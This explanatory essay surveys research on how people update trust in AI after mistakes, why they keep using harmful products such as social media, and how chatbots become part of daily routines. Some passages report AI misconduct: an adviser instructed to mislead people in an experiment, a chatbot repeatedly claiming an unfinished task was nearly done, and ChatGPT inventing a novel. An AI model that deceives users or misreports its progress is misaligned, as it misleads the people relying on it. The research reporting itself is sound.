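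### How far a mistake moves beliefs

These results show whether people switched answers, but not how much each mistake changed their opinion of the AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured that directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people each do three tasks with a simulated AI, ten rounds per task. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

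The researchers compared these estimates with a standard formula for learning from successes and failures, the Beta–Bernoulli model. It treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations. If someone starts by thinking the AI is right with probability *p*, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen *S* answers, then after *c* correct and *f* wrong answers they should believe:

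(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose a person starts with a belief of 80% and *S* is 10, which is like having seen eight right answers out of ten. After one wrong answer, the belief should fall to 8/11, or about 73%. After one right answer, it would have risen only to 9/11, or about 82%, because a success was less surprising. After all ten grammar rounds, with three right answers and seven wrong ones, the belief should be 11/20, or 55%. The AI's real accuracy is 30%, so even a perfect learner would still overestimate it.

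To estimate *S*, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required. In the example, one wrong answer would lower the belief from 80% to about 76%.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved, on average, about 95% as far as the formula required. The apparent half-speed learning therefore came largely from averaging these two groups of reports. The researchers warn against concluding that the people whose reports changed were near-perfect learners, because selecting only the reports that moved makes the response look stronger. Reports were more likely to change when the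 result differed more from what the person had expected.

People can report the same number even after their belief has changed. Suppose another person also starts at 80% but holds the belief more firmly, with *S* equal to 40. After one, two and three wrong answers in a row, the formula gives 78%, 76% and 74%. If this person rounds to the nearest ten, they will report 80, 80 and then 70. The first two reports look like stubbornness, although the person has learned exactly as much as they should have. Participants may also have left the slider where it was because they were tired.

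Rounding probably doesn't explain everything. Participants who never changed their estimate after feedback in any of the 30 rounds were off by an average of about 30 points by the end of a task, compared with about 21 for those who changed it at least once. Both groups had seen equally surprising results, so those who never changed their estimate had just as much reason to reconsider.

Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rational learning, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a person who has just watched an AI fail at grammar has some reason to doubt the same AI's travel plans. But carry-over can still mislead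 people. Someone impressed by a chatbot's prose may accept its tax advice too readily, and someone who caught it in a silly error may avoid it for a job it does well.

One algorithm's poor performance can make people less willing to use even unrelated algorithms, according to experiments by Richardson and colleagues that Biswas and colleagues cite. Outside the laboratory, a scandal at one company could also drive people away from its rivals, although many of the people who left ChatGPT during the QuitGPT boycott seem to have gone straight to a competitor.

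### Checking less after a run of successes

People also tend to check an AI less after it has worked reliably for a while, which is called automation complacency. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* gives the example of a hiring manager who asks an AI to summarise and rank hundreds of applications. The manager gradually reads fewer of them, loses a sense of what a strong candidate looks like, and so becomes less able to spot a bad ranking. The essay lists three AI tools as co-writers and has no data of its own, but it draws on older research in which doctors changed correct diagnoses after consulting a computer and pilots followed false cockpit alerts.

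Complacency can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its user checks 80% of the answers and catches every error in those. Then 2% of all answers are wrong and get past the user. If the next version gets only 4% wrong but the user relaxes and checks just 25%, that figure rises to 3%. The user has saved a lot of time, which may still be worth it if the errors are minor. Stein accepts that less checking is often efficient, because verifying an answer can take longer than producing it.

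The experiments by Jones and colleagues give some support for the idea. In the first, after the AI had been right in four conversations, it persuaded 96% of people to accept a false answer to a question they were unsure about. That figure is based on only 24 people, and the AI did nearly as well in the second experiment without any confirmed record, so its successes may have added little. The fourth experiment allows a better comparison, although the researchers had not planned it. The AI persuaded 74% of people who disagreed with it in a first conversation and 90% of those who disagreed after it had built a perfect record. Both results show how often people agreed with the AI, not how often they checked its answers, because the researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking things up.

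Jones and colleagues found that people who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, even though they had answered more of the questions correctly. This counts against Stein's argument that experts are safer because they know enough to recognise a bad answer. But few participants considered themselves advanced, so the finding may not apply to real specialists. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

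Someone who stops checking an AI's answers also stops learning about its mistakes, which puts them in much the same position as the participants who never saw the correct answers. If the AI later becomes less accurate, they may rely on it just as much as before.

### Who gets the blame

When people do notice a mistake, what they do next depends partly on whom they blame. Someone who thinks they worded the question badly will probably reword it and carry on, while someone who blames the company may switch to a rival. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied blame using short scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the place closed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible.

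The study tested whether describing AI in human terms shifts blame, for example from the company to the machine. Its 815 American participants ranked responsibility before and after reading articles about AI. Some articles described how AI systems "think" and make decisions, while others covered the same material in mechanical language. The wording made no substantial difference. Articles about the dangers of AI did change people's views of the technology, so the study could detect a shift. But it tested only one reading, and years of exposure to human-like descriptions could have an effect.

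Rankings of this kind are weak evidence of what people do after a mistake of their own, because the scenarios were about strangers and people may judge themselves more kindly or more harshly. The option "developer or deployer" also combines parties that a customer might treat differently. A diner who blames the restaurant for its chatbot's mistake may eat elsewhere next time, but the company that built the chatbot would not lose a user or receive a complaint.

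People also find it hard to judge why an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the AI that was always wrong, the average ratings were almost the same, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had told it to mislead. The distinction matters for reliance because an AI that makes honest errors about physics may still give good advice about cooking, but one set up to mislead its users could be unsafe on any subject.

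### Mistakes that users never learn about

These experiments suggest that a visible error lowers reliance when people learn about it promptly, can clearly see that it is an error and can trace it to the AI. They don't show how much each condition matters. Jones and colleagues gave people the correct answer either immediately or never, and the other experiments on learning from mistakes also gave quick, unambiguous results. No participants received the late or doubtful evidence that people often get in ordinary life.

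Some uses of AI do meet all three conditions. A programmer can run the AI's code and see it crash. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, although many have skipped that step and filed invented citations. Users who check the AI's work in such tasks have a fair chance of learning when to rely on it.

Many other tasks lack at least one of the conditions. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples where results may come too late to learn from. A person who follows a chatbot's pension advice may wait decades to find out whether it was good, and by then will be using a different system. The outcomes of job applications and business decisions depend on many things besides the AI. An applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether the AI-written cover letter was the reason. An employer who uses AI to screen applicants rarely learns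 how the rejected ones would have performed.

Historical, political and personal questions may never have an agreed answer. Someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's advice can't see what would have happened otherwise, and may rate the conversation highly whether or not the advice was good.

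## Why do people keep using products they believe are harmful?

Many people keep using a product even though they know about its harms and take them seriously. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of American college students, 57% of those who used Instagram would prefer to live in a world without it.

People may keep using a product they believe is harmful for at least five reasons. The product's benefits to the user may outweigh their personal risk. They may plan to use it less but continue out of habit. Leaving may take too much time or money, which economists call a switching cost. The product may be hard to give up while everyone else has it. Or the user may have concluded that leaving would make no difference. Several of these reasons can apply to the same person, and counting users doesn't show which ones do, but they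 predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Reason for staying | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The benefit exceeds the user's own risk | The user turns down free help to cut back, and leaves if the risk rises or a better alternative appears |
| Habit and self-control problems | The user will pay for limits on their own use, and a temporary break lowers their later use |
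| Switching costs | More users leave once they can easily move their data to a rival |
| Dependence on what others do | The user wants money to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit |
| Resignation | The user wants to avoid the harm, expects quitting to achieve nothing, and acts once an effective option appears |

### Habit and self-control

One influential economic theory treats addicts as people who plan ahead. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually involve people weighing the future and choosing what suits them best. In their model, past use builds up a stock, which affects how much a person wants the product now. In its simplest form, the stock changes like this:

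change in stock = current use − *δ* × stock

Here *δ* is the share of the stock that fades in each period. With a harmful product, a larger stock makes the person worse off, for example through bad health or lower earnings, but it can also make further use more attractive. A rational user counts the future damage as part of the product's full price. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later, which happens when a growing stock raises their desire for the product more than it raises the full price.

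Small differences can then have large effects. Suppose the stock fades by 20% a week. A person with a stock of 10 has to use 2 units a week to keep it there, and wants exactly that much. At a stock of 11 they want 2.5 units, more than the 2.2 needed to keep it steady, so the stock grows and they want still more. At a stock of 9 they want only 1.5 units, less than the 1.8 needed, so the stock shrinks until they stop altogether. A few stressful months could therefore turn an occasional user into a permanent one, even if the person was planning ahead throughout.

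Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are already unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using the product. If that is right, a user who complains about a product and keeps using it may still be better off than they would be without it.

The theory predicts that rational addicts will cut back when they learn of a future harm, and Becker and Murphy cited the fall in smoking after a 1964 US government report as evidence that many smokers did. It also predicts that rational addicts won't want a device that restricts their future choices, because they already expect to follow their own plans. People with self-control problems plan to use less tomorrow but then don't manage it. If they expect this, they may pay for a device that holds them to their plan.

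*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that looked for this kind of demand. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some of them could also use the app to set their own daily time limits. Of this group, 89% chose to do so, and the whole group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

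To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Those participants cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using less during that time made it easier to keep using less after the payments ended. Six weeks later, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who had not been paid.

The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. In their original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), they also concluded that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Both conclusions are evidence against the model of a fully rational addict, who knows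 how today's use will affect tomorrow's.

The 31% estimate may not apply to everyone. Participants had volunteered for the study, which took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were spending more time on screens. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, so an app that only offered the feature would probably have had less effect. The estimate is for minutes of use, and a person could use Instagram 31% less and still open it every day, so self-control problems explain overuse better than they explain why so few people quit.

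### Quitting alone and quitting together

A person who leaves a social network may have to move their photos, find their contacts elsewhere and learn a new app. These are switching costs, which a determined person could deal with once. But if their friends stay on the old network, they will keep missing what those friends post, however much effort they put into moving.

Companies can make leaving harder by stopping their services from working with those of rivals. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that X limited its connections with LinkedIn and Instagram, and that Meta did the same to the video app Vine. The ACCESS Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require online communication services to work together. If many people left a platform once they could follow their friends from a rival one, that would suggest their friends had been keeping them there. Letting people export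 their photos and posts would reduce only the switching costs, so comparing the effects of the two reforms could help separate the explanations.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe a product as a collective trap if people feel pressured to use it because others do, though they would prefer that it didn't exist. To look for one, they asked more than 1,000 students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers suggested they would accept it, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. TikTok users wanted an average of $55, and Instagram users $47.

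The students then said how much they would want to be paid to quit if the researchers also asked the other participants at their university to quit, some of whom presumably would. The averages fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, the students said how much they would value having every participant at their university, themselves included, quit together. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

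Many non-users would also have paid, including 83% of those not on TikTok and 56% of those not on Instagram. By their own valuation, other people's use made them worse off, although they had never chosen the product.

Self-control problems alone can't explain these answers. A student who only wanted to be free of TikTok could have quit alone, and wouldn't have demanded $55 to do it. When the researchers asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. By comparison, only 5% of respondents wanted to live in a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

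The number of students in the trap is less clear. Their valuations implied that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everyone quit for four weeks. But when the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform. The answers need not match, because a month's break on one campus is a much smaller change than abolishing an app, but that doesn't explain why support was lower for TikTok and higher for Instagram when the researchers asked directly. Older people may also worry less than students about missing out. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

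### Why willingness to pay can mislead

Economists often estimate the value of a free product from the amount people would need to give it up. By that method, TikTok was worth $55 to the average user for four weeks. But the $55 compares using TikTok with being without it while everyone else still has it. If a campus where nobody uses the platform counts as zero, the averages imply roughly these values for a typical user:

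| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Others use it and so does this student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Others use it but this student doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

Compared with a world where nobody has TikTok, a student who uses it is $24 worse off, but one who quits alone is $79 worse off, so students stay. The standard measure counts the $55 difference as a benefit. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the academic paper on the experiment, reports that this measure showed the platforms making people better off, but the result became negative once the calculation included the effect on non-users.

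A company could raise the $55 without improving its product. If it made life without an account more awkward, the $79 loss would grow and users would want more money to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and that X stops them from viewing full threads. Both features may bring in users while making people worse off.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

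Outside an experiment, it is much harder to tell why people keep using a product. In March 2018, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and a campaign urged people to delete the app. The consulting firm Creative Strategies polled 1,000 Americans in April. According to Fox News' *#DeleteFacebook?* (2018), 17% said they had removed the app from their phones and 9% said they had deleted their accounts. Fortune (2018) reported that 15% thought Facebook could do nothing to regain their trust and were ready to move on.

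Another poll found that far fewer people had quit. The National reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll at the end of April, half of American users were using Facebook as much as before and another quarter were using it more. Marketing Madness' *44% Of People Recently Updated Facebook Privacy Settings* (2018) gives figures that seem to come from the same poll, in which 1% had deleted their accounts and 4% had stopped using the site. The two polls took place within weeks of each other, so the difference between 9% in the other poll and 1% in this one shows how unreliable people's reports of quitting can be.

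People did make smaller changes. In a survey that ended in June 2018, Pew Research Center found that 74% of adult US Facebook users had adjusted their privacy settings, taken a break of several weeks or more, or deleted the app from their phones in the past year. Most of that year came before the scandal, though, so it can't have caused all of these changes.

Facebook kept growing after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018) reported 1.47 billion daily users, 11% more than a year earlier. The company, now called Meta, reported 1.59 billion for June 2019, up another 8% (Meta, 2019). India, Indonesia and the Philippines led the 2018 growth, so the worldwide total could have hidden losses elsewhere. Use in Europe fell slightly, which Facebook attributed to the EU's new privacy law, the GDPR. In Australia, monthly users stayed at about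 15 million in the year after the scandal, according to The Conversation.

People who stayed on Facebook may have become less active. *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* (Hern, 2019) cites data from the analytics firm Mixpanel showing that likes, shares and posts had fallen by almost 20% since April 2018. Privacy worries may have contributed, but people were also moving to private messages and Instagram. Facebook owned Instagram, so someone who left Facebook over privacy could easily remain a customer of the same company.

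An experiment that autumn, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), tested what happened when people did leave Facebook. The researchers recruited 2,743 American users and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median was $100 and the average $180, after the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble US users. They then offered $102 for deactivating to a random selection of the people who would accept less than that. More than 90% complied.

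Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day for participants, who spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect estimated at 25–40% of that of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy. About 80% said that deactivating had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment ended, those who had deactivated reported using Facebook's mobile app 22% less than the comparison group.

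Yet a month without Facebook reduced the payment people wanted for quitting by at most 14%, so someone who had asked for $100 might now have asked for $86. The drop suggests that people had learned something about life without Facebook or had partly lost the habit. The remaining $86 could reflect enjoyment of Facebook, or the unpleasantness of being away while everyone else was still there. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants' friends mostly stayed on Facebook. It also excluded the 39% of people who wanted $102 or more to leave, some of whom may have been the most dependent on it.

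### When leaving seems pointless

Some Facebook users may have thought that quitting would do nothing for their privacy, because companies already had their data. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, use the term digital resignation for when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider this resignation a rational response to surveillance, and argue that companies encourage it through their routine practices and benefit from it.

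The idea grew out of *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, an earlier survey report by Turow, Hennessy and Draper. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the survey found that more than half of Americans did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had. The report concluded that many people who seem to be trading their data for discounts and other benefits have given up on controlling it, contrary to marketers' claims that people make this trade knowingly.

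They also tested whether people accept these deals out of ignorance. People who knew more about how marketers use data were more willing to trade their data for a discount, when they should have been less willing if ignorance were the reason. This is good evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, but weaker evidence for resignation, because well-informed people may instead have judged the risk to be small or felt more confident about managing it.

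People who are resigned to a product's harms should still protect themselves when someone offers them an effective way to do it. Pew's finding that 54% of Facebook users had adjusted their privacy settings suggests that many had not given up entirely. But privacy choices can be hard to interpret. When the GDPR took effect, Facebook told investors that the "vast majority" of people had agreed to let it choose advertisements using information such as the websites they visited. Some may have wanted more relevant advertisements, while others may have clicked "agree" because they thought refusing was useless or wanted the message to go away.

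### Reasons for staying with AI

Much of what a chatbot does, such as translating a letter, is useful whether or not anyone else uses chatbots. Personal benefit could therefore explain more of the continued use of chatbots than of social networks. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on video diaries and long interviews conducted in 2025 with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many said that AI had made them more capable, and these users seldom changed their habits after a serious mistake.

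One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using AI, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student got investment advice that included a made-up figure, and laughed it off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. People also seemed to have little trouble switching products. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, one salesman tried the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

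The study included only people who were already using AI heavily, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad mistake. The study therefore can't show how often the benefits outweigh the errors for users in general. Google, which makes its own chatbot, funded the research and employed several of the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that feeling more capable is different from being more capable, and several participants worried that they were losing skills.

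Other people have much less choice, including the many employees who must use AI at work. In *Fad, Fraud, or Future?*, a study of why people accept or resist ChatGPT, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found both organisational and social influences. They also list the tension between compulsory and voluntary use as a paradox. An employee who has to use a chatbot may think it harmful and still use it every day, because the realistic way to stop using it is to find another job.

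Competition can also keep people using a product they believe is harmful, even when no employer requires it. The Irish Times' *‘More harmful than helpful’* (2026) describes graduate job hunting as an AI "arms race". Suppose each applicant uses a chatbot to send five times as many applications, but employers fill the same number of jobs. Applicants as a group gain nothing, and employers have far more to read, yet anyone who stops using the chatbot falls behind. Students graded on a curve could face the same problem. But chatbots may leave some applicants better off, such as those who are good at a job but bad at writing cover letters. To find out who is worse off, researchers could ask applicants what they would pay for a rule that stopped every applicant, including themselves, from using AI.

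Surveys of young Americans fit several of these explanations. EMARKETER's *Gen Z questions AI’s creative and productivity promises* (2026) cites a survey by Gallup and two partners in which 51% of people aged 14 to 29 used AI at least weekly, up from 47% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who said AI made them angry rose by nine points to 31%, and the share who felt excited fell by 14 points. Angry users may feel that they have to use AI, or they may find it helpful despite their anger about its effect on society. However, the overall figures don't show whether the angry people are the ones using it.

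Some young people may also be resigned to AI. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) uses "AI resignation" to describe how young people encounter AI as a seemingly inevitable force that can make them feel less able to act. A German actor in the study by Beacock and colleagues felt powerless over what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. She was probably right that giving up her own chatbot would change very little, so her continued use doesn't mean her worries were shallow.

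### Could staying show that a product is worth having?

Many economists give more weight to what people choose than to what they say. Anyone can complain about Facebook to a pollster, but leaving means giving something up, so people who stay presumably get some benefit. The Facebook experiment supports this up to a point. Multiplying the average payment people wanted for leaving by the number of US users gives a value of $31 billion for four weeks, and even a 14% reduction would leave about $27 billion.

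People can use a product more than they would like and still gain a lot from it, so self-control problems don't overturn the argument either. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that overuse cost people about $4.62 each over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across all American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. In their experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

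The $31 billion, like the $55 for TikTok, may partly reflect people's wish to avoid being left out. The campus experiment is a better test, and it found that the average TikTok or Instagram user would have paid to be rid of the platform. But 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users did not put a negative value on the platform's existence, so a ban would have taken something useful from many of them.

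Nobody in these studies asked chatbot users the same question. A person who uses a chatbot to understand a letter from the tax office would probably have little reason to care if everyone else stopped using chatbots, but a graduate who uses one only to keep up with other applicants might gladly pay for everyone else to stop.

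## What happens to complaints once a technology is part of daily life?

People who have built a technology into their routines often deal with its faults by changing how they use it, and the maker may never hear about those faults. They are more likely to complain when something disrupts their routine, which is sometimes a change meant to protect them. Media researchers call fitting a new technology into one's routines, spaces and identity "domestication", by analogy with taming a wild animal.

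### How a household domesticates a computer

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992), in *Consuming Technologies*, described the household as a "moral economy". A household earns and spends money like any other economic unit, but its members decide what to buy and how to use it according to their own values, tastes and history. The same device can therefore play a different part in each home. One family might turn the television off at dinner because it values conversation, while another eats in front of it.

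The three researchers divided domestication into four overlapping processes: appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) briefly defines each, and a home computer can illustrate all four.

Appropriation is how a technology gets into the home. Before buying a computer, people imagine how they would use it, and they may disagree. Parents might want it for homework, while children might want it for games.

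Objectification means giving the technology a physical place. Some parents put the computer in a shared room to keep an eye on what their children do with it, according to *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption* (Haddon, 2006). In homes where somebody worked remotely, families sometimes moved the equipment from room to room as the children grew and needed more space.

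Incorporation means giving a technology a place in the day. A parent who works at home might use the computer during school hours and hand it over to a child at four o'clock, on condition that homework comes before games. After a few months the family may follow this timetable without thinking about it.

In conversion, people use the technology to tell outsiders something about themselves. Some remote workers left their equipment on view to prove that they had a real job.

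Silverstone and his colleagues thought that households often changed the computer more than it changed their routines. But people also come to depend on the technologies they have domesticated. Haddon found that British users of the telephone, and later of mobile phones and email, had organised their lives around them and struggled to imagine going back. When a connection failed, they felt shocked and deprived.

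Makers can speed up domestication by making a strange product look familiar. *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies* (Silverstone and Haddon, 1996) retells the historian Adrian Forty's account of early radio. A set sold in 1924 displayed its valves and wires like laboratory equipment. Later manufacturers hid them in wooden cabinets that suited a living room. A chatbot that looks like an ordinary messaging app may also seem familiar.

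Norwegian researchers extended the idea from homes to whole societies. Haddon's example is Knut Sørensen's work on how Norway domesticated the car. A country that takes up the car also builds roads, writes traffic laws and licenses drivers, and people choose homes and jobs assuming they can drive. A family that gives up its car still has to live in a society organized around driving. People who are upset about road deaths may therefore campaign for a lower speed limit but keep driving.

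### Why people adjust before they leave

Domestication studies suggest that people usually try to control a troublesome technology before they give it up, although the researchers did not set out to predict how people respond to harm. British households worried about the cost of outgoing calls and disliked incoming calls at awkward times, so they found ways to limit both. In a survey for a telephone company, Haddon found that cost was a concern across social classes in several European countries. People complained to others in their household about their calls and tried to restrict those calls. A telephone company that counted only the complaints it received would have missed these arguments.

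The internet brought other problems into the home. *‘The Bald Guy Just Ate an Orange’*, a study based on 25 interviews in a town near Dublin, describes people who worked from home and struggled to keep work separate from family life. They kept working at home and tried to manage the boundary. Parents' worries about children's phones can lead to similar efforts. Haddon (2016), in *Análisis de la domesticación*, notes that parents intervene because they often pay for these devices and have long worried about children's use of technology.

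Someone who gives up a technology they rely on in many small ways has to rebuild each routine. A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals, draft emails and explain homework would need a new way of doing all three. Switching to a similar chatbot is much easier because the routines can stay the same. This may be one reason people who left ChatGPT during the QuitGPT boycott could move to Claude so quickly.

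A workaround can also remove the reason to complain. Suppose a chatbot keeps getting dates wrong, and a user learns to look up every date. The user is now fairly safe from the error and has little reason to report it. The developer sees a daily user who doesn't complain, while newcomers who haven't learned to check the dates still get wrong ones.

### Refusing, giving up and starting again

Some people never adopt a technology. Haddon describes older people in 1990s Britain whose earlier experiences had convinced them that certain devices were not for them, and poor single parents who did not consider buying a computer. Others wanted to use the internet but knew nobody who could help them. Some middle-class families refused satellite dishes because they thought the neighbours might see them as "the type of people who watch TV all day".

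People would complain to a company about few of these reasons, but researchers could find them by asking. When a British cable company wanted to know why managers and professionals weren't subscribing, Silverstone and Haddon found that many of them had only short, scattered periods of free time on weekdays. Every package the company sold included films, which were too long to fit. The industry later offered cheaper packages without films, though Haddon didn't know whether the research had influenced that decision.

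People also give up products they have bought. Silverstone and Haddon interviewed early buyers of CD-i, a multimedia player that Philips launched in the early 1990s. Within six months, two of the four households they describe had abandoned the machine or passed it on, mainly because it had too little good software. In one household the buyer's grandchildren took it over. Four households are too few to show how common this was, but they do show that people can buy a product without it becoming part of their daily life, which sales figures don't capture.

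Domestication can also start again after it seems to have finished. When a child leaves home, a worker retires or the maker changes the product, people have to decide again what the product is for. Someone who had stopped using it may then start again without having changed their mind about its faults.

### What domestication theory cannot predict

Domestication theory explains why people might keep using a product better than it explains when they will stop. A household that makes rules for a harmful device is domesticating it, and if the household throws the device out, domestication has failed. The theory can describe both outcomes afterwards, but it doesn't specify how much harm it takes before a new rule is no longer enough, so a regulator could not use it to forecast how many people will quit after a scandal.

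Most of the evidence comes from interviews and observation in small numbers of homes. Haddon accepts that this research generally doesn't try to prove that social trends exist. It is better at showing what a rule or routine means to the people who follow it. The theory also began with televisions, telephones and home computers, which families often shared. Later researchers applied it to mobile phones and small businesses, but a person may use a chatbot on their own phone without having to negotiate with anyone, or even tell the rest of the household.

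Researchers can test part of the theory on a larger scale with usage records. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of the group was probably new to it. Individuals changed their habits very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and they completed at most 2% more tasks. Changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because later newcomers behaved differently from earlier ones.

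These results fit the idea that people settle into routines with a chatbot, and suggest they do so early. But Hicke and Tomlinson, who did the research at Microsoft, measured broad features such as the type of task and the length of sentences. A person could start checking every answer in another browser tab without changing any of these measures. The study also didn't examine what users did after a harmful mistake.

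### How students handled ChatGPT's mistakes

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a university in the north-eastern United States. The histories ran from December 2022 to January 2024 and contained 1,631 conversations, with 10,536 messages in total. Two researchers developed categories by reading 1,882 of the messages, and an AI model then applied the categories to the rest.

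*From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same students, matches their behaviour to the four processes. Students first experimented with ChatGPT (appropriation), then learned its conventions and built up their own stock of prompts (objectification). They used it routinely for homework and exam preparation (incorporation), and dealt with university rules and other people's views about acceptable use (conversion). Their use fell during holidays, which is consistent with ChatGPT having become part of their academic routine.

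When ChatGPT made a mistake, students often tried to repair the conversation. Some rejected the answer and asked again. One supplied the correct equation after noticing that ChatGPT had left the density out of an engineering calculation. Another wrote, "i said its A, so say that". Some students became more polite after an error, and one reassured ChatGPT that there was no problem. Ammari and colleagues call the skill of diagnosing and recovering from such failures "repair literacy".

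Students rarely went from correcting an answer to questioning whether the system was reliable. Only 7 of the 36 showed what the researchers call trust calibration, such as asking ChatGPT whether it was sure. The researchers treated the word "wrong" as a sign of trouble and counted 80 uses, but this probably misses many objections. ChatGPT's replies included "I apologize" 415 times.

Sometimes a student left without complaining. One was looking for recent young adult fiction, and ChatGPT recommended "Floodlight", a novel it had invented, complete with a plot and a publication date. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and ended the session.

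Ammari and colleagues interpret such departures as a quiet loss of trust. They may be right, but the chat history would look the same if the student had believed ChatGPT and gone to look for the book.

The sample was small and included only students willing to share their chat histories. The results of this kind of analysis also depend heavily on interpretation, as the two papers show. The 2025 paper reported that students used ChatGPT for emotional support in a significant portion of the conversations. The 2026 paper found that only a few messages expressed real personal difficulty, and that nearly all of these had a practical purpose, such as writing an email about a student's poor mental health. The later paper deserves more weight because it gives counts and examples for this finding.

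### When Replika changed

Replika is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. In 2023 its maker changed how it responded to users, and new filters limited erotic conversation. In *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, Péter Nagy and Gina Neff studied Reddit posts about the changes and found that users developed "re-domestication strategies", ways of coming to terms with a companion that no longer behaved as they expected. They call Replika "quasi-domesticated" because its users have to keep finding new ways to fit it into their lives. A company can alter a chatbot overnight, whereas a television from the 1980s generally stayed the same after a family had found a place for it.

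Depounti and Natale (2025) show in *Wild dreams and small routines* how ordinary life with Replika could be. In late 2023, they interviewed 20 women who used it. Many talked to it in the morning and again after work. One woman who couldn't find paneer in a shop asked her Replika what to buy instead, and it suggested tofu. Another told it she planned to mop the floor, and it proposed a "mopping party".

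Some of the women were unhappy about the changes but kept using the app. One said her Replika had told her it felt pain after the filters arrived in February 2023. Another, who had used it every day during the Covid-19 pandemic, thought it used to have feelings and opinions. "He's just an AI now," she said. Every woman in the study logged in at least once a day, so the interviews can't show how many others had left because of the changes.

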